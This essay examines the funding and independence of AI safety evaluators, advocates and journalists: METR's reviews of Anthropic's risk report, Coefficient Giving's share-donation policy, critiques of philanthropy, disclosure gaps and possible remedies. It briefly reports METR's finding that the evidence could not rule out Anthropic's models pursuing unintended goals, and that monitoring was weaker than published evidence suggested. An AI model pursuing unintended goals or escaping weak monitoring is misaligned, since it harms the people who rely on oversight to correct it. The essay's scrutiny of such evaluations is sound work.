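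At OpenAI, the shares created the opposite temptation, because a shareholder in Anthropic might gain from a harsh report on its main rival. It is therefore worth checking whether Redwood's funding made the investigators too hard on OpenAI, and whether OpenAI's control over access made them too gentle. There is no reason to expect the two pressures to cancel out.

### What would show bias

METR published two reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report in the month before the company listed its shares. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) considered whether Anthropic's models might pursue goals that nobody intended. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026) covered the danger of AI speeding up its own development.

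| | October review | November review |
|---|---|---|
| What METR saw | Anthropic's internal risk report | A private version of the report and extensive other data |
| Anthropic's power over the text | Could veto the review or redact any part | Could redact non-public information |
| What METR told readers | Anthropic redacted nothing | METR described every redaction important to its conclusions |
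| Agreement | Catastrophic risk was low | Catastrophic risk was low |
| Disagreement | The evidence could not rule out misalignment | The models may already have crossed an early warning threshold |

METR's October review called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR agreed that the risk was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and only slightly to Anthropic's safeguards. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Anthropic is unlikely to have wanted investors to read this 30 days before the listing, so the review is evidence against the idea that METR protects the company.

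The two reviews are weaker evidence of METR's independence than they might be, for three reasons. Both accepted Anthropic's main conclusion, as a lenient evaluator would, though a fair one would too if Anthropic were right. Anthropic could have blocked the October review, and readers might never have heard of it, so published reviews may be unusually favourable. METR does not name Coefficient among its donors, so its behaviour is little guide to how evaluators that depend on Coefficient's grants, such as Redwood, behave.

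A stronger test would compare evaluators with different funders. If evaluators funded by an Anthropic shareholder consistently rated Anthropic's evidence more favourably than a government institute did, but did not do the same for Google or OpenAI, that would suggest bias. This comparison is easier when one evaluator examines several companies at once, as in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same four weeks. Another test would remove the company's name from written safety claims and check whether evaluators' ratings change, although experts would often guess the company.

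### Giving the shares away

In October 2026 Coefficient adopted a policy for conflicts of this kind, to keep its work on AI policy "credibly independent" of the companies it funds. It sometimes invests in for-profit companies that work on AI safety or protection against biological threats. From now on it will donate any shares it receives from these investments to a charity that supplies mosquito nets, according to Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). Manifund reports that Coefficient expects these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027.

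The policy does not cover Moskovitz's Anthropic shares, which are the conflict that Coefficient's critics complain about. It prevents only new conflicts, because it applies "going forward" to shares that Coefficient receives from its own investments, and Moskovitz bought into Anthropic years ago. It also applies only "by default", which leaves room for exceptions.

The separation is incomplete even for new shares. Coefficient has supported the Against Malaria Foundation for 15 years. If a $10 million stake grew to $50 million, the malaria charity would be $40 million richer and Coefficient could give it less. Coefficient therefore still has an interest in the shares' value, though a much weaker one than if it owned them. Selling the shares at once and donating the cash would remove that interest, but shares in a young company are often hard to sell, and the foundation expects no cash for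 some time.

Anthropic's shares now trade publicly, so the nonprofit that holds this stake could sell it on a schedule announced in advance. Meanwhile, Good Ventures and Coefficient could disclose the holding with every grant to an organisation that evaluates AI companies. If the shares kept rising, selling would leave the nonprofit with less to give away. A donor who thinks that loss would be too great should at least let someone else fund the evaluation of Anthropic.

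### Other safeguards

Astralis Foundation avoids this problem earlier, when it raises money. It accepts nothing from major AI companies or their employees, from governments, or from political parties active in AI policy, and none of its more than a dozen donors dominates its funding. It is also considering work on the oversight of AI companies, where these rules would be especially useful. However, Manifund's description of the rules doesn't mention investors, who can have as much at stake in a company as its staff.

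Having several donors, none of whom gives a majority of its money, protects an evaluator from the displeasure of any one of them. The field as a whole couldn't follow this rule without losing much of its funding. By Manifund's figures, donors other than Coefficient gave $157 million in 2025. If no organisation could get more than half of its money from Coefficient, Coefficient could have given at most another $157 million, and total giving would have fallen from $566 million to $314 million. It makes more sense to apply the rule only to organisations that judge particular companies, and not to, say, training programmes. An evaluator's donors would also need separate sources of wealth.

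Multi-year general support helps protect an evaluator's independence. An evaluator that has already received three years of funding can publish its next report even if a donor disliked the last one, and it can afford to turn down a company that offers bad terms. This protection weakens as renewal approaches. Redwood's newer grant of more than $70 million over two years, which Coefficient named in September 2026, makes Redwood secure for now, but replacing that much money from other donors would be very hard.

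Publication rights matter at least as much as funding, and METR's have improved. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff company computers, a place to work, and nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk team. Anthropic has no veto over the publication of their risk analysis, according to the Japanese news story *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared such arrangements to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees.

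Gyges rejects the comparison because Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has over it, and because METR has too few people for the job. METR lists 25 technical staff apart from its leadership, so committing six to one company is a lot. Working inside Anthropic may also strengthen the friendships that Gyges worries about. Still, these six can learn things that a fully independent outsider without access could not. A contract could reduce the risk of sudden expulsion by fixing the length of the access and letting METR announce it if Anthropic ended the access early.

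### Checking one evaluator

An outsider can test an evaluator's independence from a particular company with six questions. Here they are for METR and Anthropic.

1. **Who pays the salaries, and where did that money come from?** METR takes no money from AI companies and names many of its donors. They include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large funding round, and which Moskovitz joined as a funder in 2026. METR's *About* page gives no amounts, so it doesn't show whether any donor provides more than half.
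2. **What would the evaluator lose if the company were angry?** METR would lose free use of Anthropic's models and the access of its six embedded staff. Donors could pay for the models but could not buy back the access.
3. **Who chose the questions and the evidence?** In October, METR saw only a report that Anthropic had written. It saw much more for the November review, and the embedded staff should be able to look for evidence themselves.
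4. **Who can change or block the findings?** Anthropic could veto the October review. For the November one it could only redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had done so.
5. **Do the staff have friends or job prospects at the company?** METR acknowledges strong social ties between some of its staff and people at AI companies. A reader should look for a statement that those staff took no part in the assessment.
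6. **Has the evaluator published anything the company would have preferred to keep quiet?** Yes, twice in the month before Anthropic's shares were listed.

Going by these answers, METR takes no money from Anthropic but still needs its permission. Most of the remaining pressures on METR favour leniency, so its criticisms of Anthropic deserve more trust than its reassurances. METR could easily improve its answer to the first question by publishing the share of its income that comes from each large donor.

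## Holding the funders to account

Even donors who never interfere with an evaluator's findings help decide whether it exists. Nobody elected Dustin Moskovitz, Cari Tuna or Jaan Tallinn, but their money has influenced which AI risks researchers study, who advises legislators and what journalists cover.

### Reich's critique and his defence

Rob Reich, the Stanford theorist who debated Alexander Berger, says in Asterisk that he has "both a severe critique and a redemption story" about big philanthropy. The critique is that foundations turn private wealth into public power. Reich's *Repugnant to the Very Idea of a Democratic Society?* objects to their low accountability, lasting donor control and generous tax subsidies. A company with a useless product loses customers and a wasteful politician can lose an election, but a foundation that wastes money loses only the money, and its grantees have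 good reason not to complain.

The tax subsidy gives taxpayers a stake in the gift. Suppose a Californian founder owns $1 billion of shares that cost almost nothing. The founder could owe more than $330 million in tax after selling them, but would owe none after giving them to a charity. The founder directs the whole gift, though the public has arguably paid for a third of it. This estimate overstates the subsidy if the founder would otherwise have kept the shares and never owed the tax.

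Marginal Revolution's *Rob Reich on philanthropy and what foundations are good for* (2013) quotes Reich's two-part defence of foundations. First, they can weaken "government orthodoxy", because officials no longer decide alone which public goods people get. Second, they can run long, risky experiments that companies and elected officials would avoid. On the second argument, foundations' lack of accountability is an advantage, because neither voters nor customers can punish them for failing. Reich still calls foundations "plutocratic", in a passage quoted in Boston Review's *Democratize Pluralism and Discovery*, and asks whether they can serve democratic ends anyway.

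Others doubt that donors need a special defence. *Defending Philanthropy Against Democracy*, a post on an effective altruism forum, argues that critics hold philanthropy to an unusually high standard and that most private giving involves no unfair procedure. A founder can buy a $10 million yacht without public approval, so it seems odd to require it for a $10 million donation to AI testing. The comparison is weaker when a donor funds a campaign to change the law, because a law binds everyone.

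*doing good in an age of big tech and declining democracy*, by the philosopher Crary (2026), warns that philanthropy can be "mere reputation laundering" and that even honest attempts to do good can go wrong. Corporate gifts are the easiest to suspect. *Anthropic is worth $965 billion and just hired 1,000 coaches for nonprofits* (Gamboa, 2026) reports that Anthropic is spending $150 million to place 1,000 fellows trained in its chatbot, Claude, with nonprofits, and that at least 400 host organisations will get $10,000 and free credits. The nonprofits may benefit a great deal, and some will probably become paying customers of Anthropic.

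### How well the arguments fit AI safety

The argument about experiments fits the field's history. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, made AI risk a priority in 2016, seven years before the UK opened its AI Security Institute. But an experiment is useful to the public only if somebody checks the results, and donors in this field have published few fair tests of their grants.

The argument about government orthodoxy applies less well when one donor supplies 72 per cent of the giving that Manifund recorded for 2025. Coefficient's influence may also grow faster than its budget. Manifund reports that Coefficient is expanding its advice to other major philanthropists, so the number of donors could rise while Coefficient's staff guide more of the decisions.

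Even one large donor is an independent voice when a government dismisses the risks of AI. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that in September 2026 President Trump said AI would not take over the world and called the idea "a hoax". His administration does fund some safety research through AI Forge, but leaving the whole subject to officials who answer to him would be risky.

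Reich's critique applies whether or not a donor fears AI. In *A New Age of Trillionaire Philanthropy Is Coming. Democracies Should Be Wary*, McKey (2025) worries about donors who would speed up technology and dismantle the institutions in its way. People who are happy for Moskovitz to pay for AI policy should ask whether they would accept a donor with the same power who wanted no rules at all.

### Which research gets money

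Donors can influence public research budgets as well as their own. The US National Science Foundation's $10.9 million AI safety programme was a formal partnership with Open Philanthropy, according to the newsletter *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. Concern about donors' influence on science predates AI safety. *Nonprofit Quarterly* quotes a science policy analyst who thought that the "preferences of individuals with huge amounts of money" were starting to shape science more than national priorities or peer review did.

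Critics say the field's focus on extreme risks draws attention away from present harms. AlgorithmWatch's *Position Paper* argues that superintelligence gets "outsized attention" while existing models urgently need governing. The organisation, which studies automated decision-making, takes long-term risks seriously but does not want them to be the only focus.

The evidence that AI safety funding crowds out money for work on present harms is weak. Moskovitz would probably not have spent his AI safety budget on audits of hiring software, and donors concerned with present harms have announced about $900 million in funding. AI safety funding is more likely to draw away researchers, because a young researcher who could study either subject may choose the better-paid jobs.

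Public attention doesn't seem to be a fixed quantity either. In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich published three survey experiments on more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. The experiments measured the effect of short texts on ordinary readers, so the finding may not apply to legislators, who have limited time and may have to choose between two bills.

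### Fellows and advocates

Donors can also pay for people who advise governments. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which started with Open Philanthropy's money, pays fellows to work in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Politico reported in October 2023 that some fellows worked in offices that were helping to write AI rules. Horizon said that its funders did not choose the placements. But a donor can influence policy without choosing placements, by paying for a programme that attracts people who already share its concerns.

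In December 2023 Politico reported that AI companies, including Google and Microsoft, were also helping to pay for AI specialists in Congress, through a fellowship run by the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Congress relies on specialists funded by outsiders partly because it employs few technical experts. It could reduce both philanthropic and corporate influence by hiring its own.

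Wang (2026), in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, an article in the student publication The Stanford Review, alleges a "premeditated effort" to build support for a government-mandated slowdown through political committees, philanthropies, research nonprofits and advocacy groups. Many of these groups share donors, and Tallinn openly favours speed limits on AI. But organising to change a law is ordinary politics, and a shared donor doesn't prove that people changed their views for money, since many took their jobs because they were already worried about AI.

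Safety donors are also far from dominating Washington. In 2025 the AI industry spent about 340 times as much on federal lobbying as the Center for AI Safety's political arm did. That comparison omits fellowships and other advocacy groups, but including them probably wouldn't close the gap.

### Paying for journalism

In October 2026 the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pledged $10 million for AI coverage by the end of 2027. *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) describes the center as close to the AI safety movement. The grants can pay for new reporting teams, media ventures and series, according to *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* (Roush, 2026).

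The first grant was $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, an NPR video podcast hosted by Kevin Roose and Casey Newton. NPR will also receive a separate $250,000 (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*). Tarbell also runs a one-year fellowship with nine months in a newsroom. Past hosts include CBS News, *TIME* and *MIT Technology Review*, according to Tarbell Center's *Fellowship*.

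Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* records about $26 million in grants to Tarbell since 2022, 89 per cent of it from Coefficient and 8 per cent from Tallinn. Coefficient also pays for much of the research on AI risk that Tarbell-funded reporters might examine. A reporter on a Tarbell grant would need unusual confidence to investigate Coefficient.

None of this shows that the coverage is biased. A researcher could test for bias by removing the bylines and comparing Tarbell fellows' stories with those of other reporters at the same outlets. Meanwhile, newsrooms can name Tarbell and its main donor beside each story it helped pay for.

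AI companies fund newsrooms too. OpenAI is giving the Lenfest Institute's AI fellowships for news organisations another $10 million, half in cash and half in product credits (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships*). OpenAI is the only funder of this round. A local newspaper that relies on free OpenAI products has its own reason to criticise the company less.

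### The map and the White House

In October 2026 Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the newsletter AI Panic, published a map of the network of organisations that warn about AI, with a total of $2.879 billion. The figure is plausible as a sum of funding over many years, since the grants in Manifund's Trace database add up to more. It cannot be a single year's spending, because it is about five times what the donors in Manifund's table gave in 2025.

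Any such total combines money donors have promised with money charities have spent. A third of Coefficient's $160 million grant to Resolution, for instance, depends on conditions that Resolution may not meet. A total can also count the same money twice when one organisation passes it to another. Much of the money pays for technical research rather than persuasion. The map is useful for seeing who funds whom, but the total does not measure the size of a campaign.

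Trump's allies had already adopted the idea of a single network. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that in 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of a $1 billion plot to turn people against AI. In September 2026, after leaders of AI companies called for slower development, the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism". *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) describes an organised effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy.

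A memo that circulated in the White House that month accused the movement of preferring "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families". Curi and Caputo (2026) report in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* that a political adviser to Trump who did not work in the White House wrote it. The jibe about shrimp refers to the movement's interest in animal welfare and has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous.

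The administration's serious argument is that safety rules would help China overtake the United States. That is a reason to examine each proposed rule, but a donor's unpopular views on animals are not evidence for or against any rule. The campaign may not be working. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cites a Politico poll in which 63 per cent of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity.

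The attacks have some basis in who these donors and their grantees are. Forlini also cites a 2024 survey in which 70 per cent of effective altruists leaned left and 69 per cent were men. The movement has critics on the left too. Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, argues that Silicon Valley's elite embraced it because it justified their hoarding of wealth. Gyauch-Lewis thinks these donors serve the technology industry, which the White House thinks they obstruct.

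eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) reports that the movement has faced accusations of cult-like behaviour and alarmism. Its best-known defender is Peter Singer. Singer (2026), in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it*, replies that donors following GiveWell have directed $1.4 billion to charities expected to save more than 340,000 lives. This is a good answer to the charge that the movement cares more about shrimp than people, but it doesn't show that the AI grants are wise. Anthropic's leaders have mostly distanced themselves from the movement. Coefficient has pointed to its plan to give away shares in companies it invests in, which answers only part of the complaint about its independence.

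### What outsiders can check

Disclosure would let people judge these arguments for themselves. The table shows what Manifund could and could not find by 1 November 2026.

| Funder | Public | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | A database of grants with amounts | Three recent grants worth over $240 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | Programmes and some individual projects | A list of AI resilience grants |
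| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Each recommended grant, and totals by donor | The names of two of its twelve evaluators |
| Longview Philanthropy | Total giving, and the number of groups its AI fund supported | What the AI fund spent |
| Lightcone Commons | The names of six funders | What four of them gave |

Coefficient's omissions matter most because of their size. Its database listed $240.6 million of grants from its main AI fund for 2026, about as much as the three missing grants combined. Anyone relying on the database would have seen only about half of the money. Coefficient did announce all three grants elsewhere, so it wasn't hiding them, but few readers would know to look there.

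The OpenAI Foundation's gap is harder to excuse, because five months had passed since it said it was finalising its AI resilience grants. A funder may need to hold back details until contracts are signed or to protect a sensitive project, but it could still publish how much it has paid and how much it is withholding.

Lightcone Commons has become less open. When it launched in July, it listed an amount for each expected funder, including two anonymous ones, but by November its site listed amounts for only two funders. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lowered its 2026 total by about $1.4 million within two weeks, and outsiders could notice the change only because the fund had published the earlier figure.

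### What the attorneys general required of OpenAI

State attorneys general supervise charities in the United States, which gave them unusual power over OpenAI, the richest donor in this field. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based, negotiated conditions in return for not opposing the change.

The OpenAI Foundation kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. When deciding on safety and security issues, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not its shareholders' profits. A safety committee of the foundation's board can stop the release of a model. OpenAI must also tell the attorneys general before making major changes to how it is governed.

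At first, every director of the OpenAI Foundation except the safety committee's chair, Zico Kolter, also sat on the company's board. The Delaware terms gave the foundation a year to have at least two directors who were not on the company's board, including the safety committee's chair. Paul Christiano joined the foundation's board in September 2026, which would meet that requirement if he stays off the company's board. The foundation announced his appointment about seven weeks before the deadline.

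Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen argued that the foundation would control the company only on paper. Mowshowitz thought it had given up far too much of its claim on future profits. Both criticisms have merit. People who oversee both the foundation and the company will rarely overrule themselves, and outsiders might not hear about a release that the safety committee chose not to stop. But the conditions gave two public officials grounds to intervene, which they lack with most donors.

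The conditions deal much more with control of OpenAI than with giving. They reserve none of the foundation's wealth for independent safety work, and the missing list of grants suggests they haven't made the foundation a particularly open donor.

### When a demand for disclosure intimidates

In 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas (legal orders to hand over evidence) to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, as part of its lawsuit with Elon Musk. OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk, who owns a rival AI company, was funding their opposition to its restructuring.

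OpenAI had some reason to ask. Musk had been an early donor to the Future of Life Institute, one of the seven groups, and Encode, another of them, had filed a brief supporting part of his case. But OpenAI also asked Encode for its communications about a California bill on AI safety. Nathan Calvin, Encode's lawyer, said that a sheriff's deputy brought the subpoena to his home while he was having dinner. Tyler Johnston, who runs a small watchdog called the Midas Project, said that insurers refused to cover it afterwards.

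Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the subpoenas by pointing to Encode's role in the case and asking who was behind it. Sacks attacked safety groups the same week. Groups that spoke to Zeff (2025) for *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* saw both as attempts to intimidate critics. OpenAI could easily afford the lawyers, but a nonprofit with a few staff could lose months of work to a subpoena even if it had nothing to hide.

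Disclosure is less threatening when one rule applies to every large funder and covers only the grants it makes. A rule that exposed small donors would be worse. In 2021 the US Supreme Court struck down California's requirement that charities give the state the names of their major donors, partly because people might stop giving for fear of reprisals. A rule about large grants still has a drawback, since it is easier to draw a map like Weiss-Blatt's or make accusations like Sacks's about donors who publish their grants than about those who hide behind a donor-advised fund. Applying the rule to donor-advised funds too would remove the advantage of hiding.

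### Five remedies

| Remedy | Main cost | Likely effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing grants within 30 days | Some staff time | Outsiders can check funders' claims | Opponents can target grantees |
| Outside seats on boards | Slower decisions | Someone can object before a grant | Donors may choose friendly outsiders |
| Payout rules | Less freedom to wait | Money reaches charities sooner | Donors still choose the projects |
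| Pooled public funds | Donors give up some choices | Public panels choose some projects | Donors can stop contributing |
| Taxation and public spending | Donors lose part of their wealth | Elected governments decide | They may spend nothing on safety |

Prompt publication of grants is the best place to start. It doesn't give anybody a vote, but every other remedy works better when people can see where the money went. Coefficient made 232 grants in 2025, and publishing them would take about a quarter of one employee's year if each one took two hours.

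Outside directors could challenge a bad decision before the money is paid out. Reich has proposed opening foundations to peer review and limiting how long they last, according to Giving Compass. Reviewers should be publicly named and come from outside the donor's circle. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's troubled 2026 round, advisers caused much confusion because applicants didn't know who the advisers were or what power they had.

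Payout rules would do more to speed up giving than to make it democratic. A 5 per cent payout from the OpenAI Foundation alone would be more than AI safety could quickly absorb. The foundation would have to spend most of the money outside the field, and its board would still decide who received it.

A pooled public fund transfers some funding decisions from donors to a publicly appointed panel. If Coefficient gave a tenth of its 2026 budget to such a fund, the panel would have $100 million, about nine times the size of the National Science Foundation's programme. The UK's Alignment Project already combines government, company and donor money. The panel would need several years of funding in advance, or its members might avoid projects that the donor disliked.

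Taxation is the most complete answer to Reich's critique. Bella DeVaan of the Institute for Policy Studies, a progressive research organisation, told Gamboa that AI companies can't define their own "altruistic mandate" because "that has to be determined by the public". A 35 per cent tax on the $112 billion of shares that Anthropic's founders have pledged would raise a one-off sum of about $39 billion. Congress would need to spend nearly 5 per cent of that on AI safety to match what Manifund's donors expected to give in 2026 alone.

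A Congress that agreed with Trump would probably spend the revenue from taxing these gifts on something else. Voters could object at the next election, which they can't do to Coefficient, but research teams that lost their funding in the meantime might not survive. A government that wanted to replace donors would therefore do better to build up its own safety budget before taxing the gifts.
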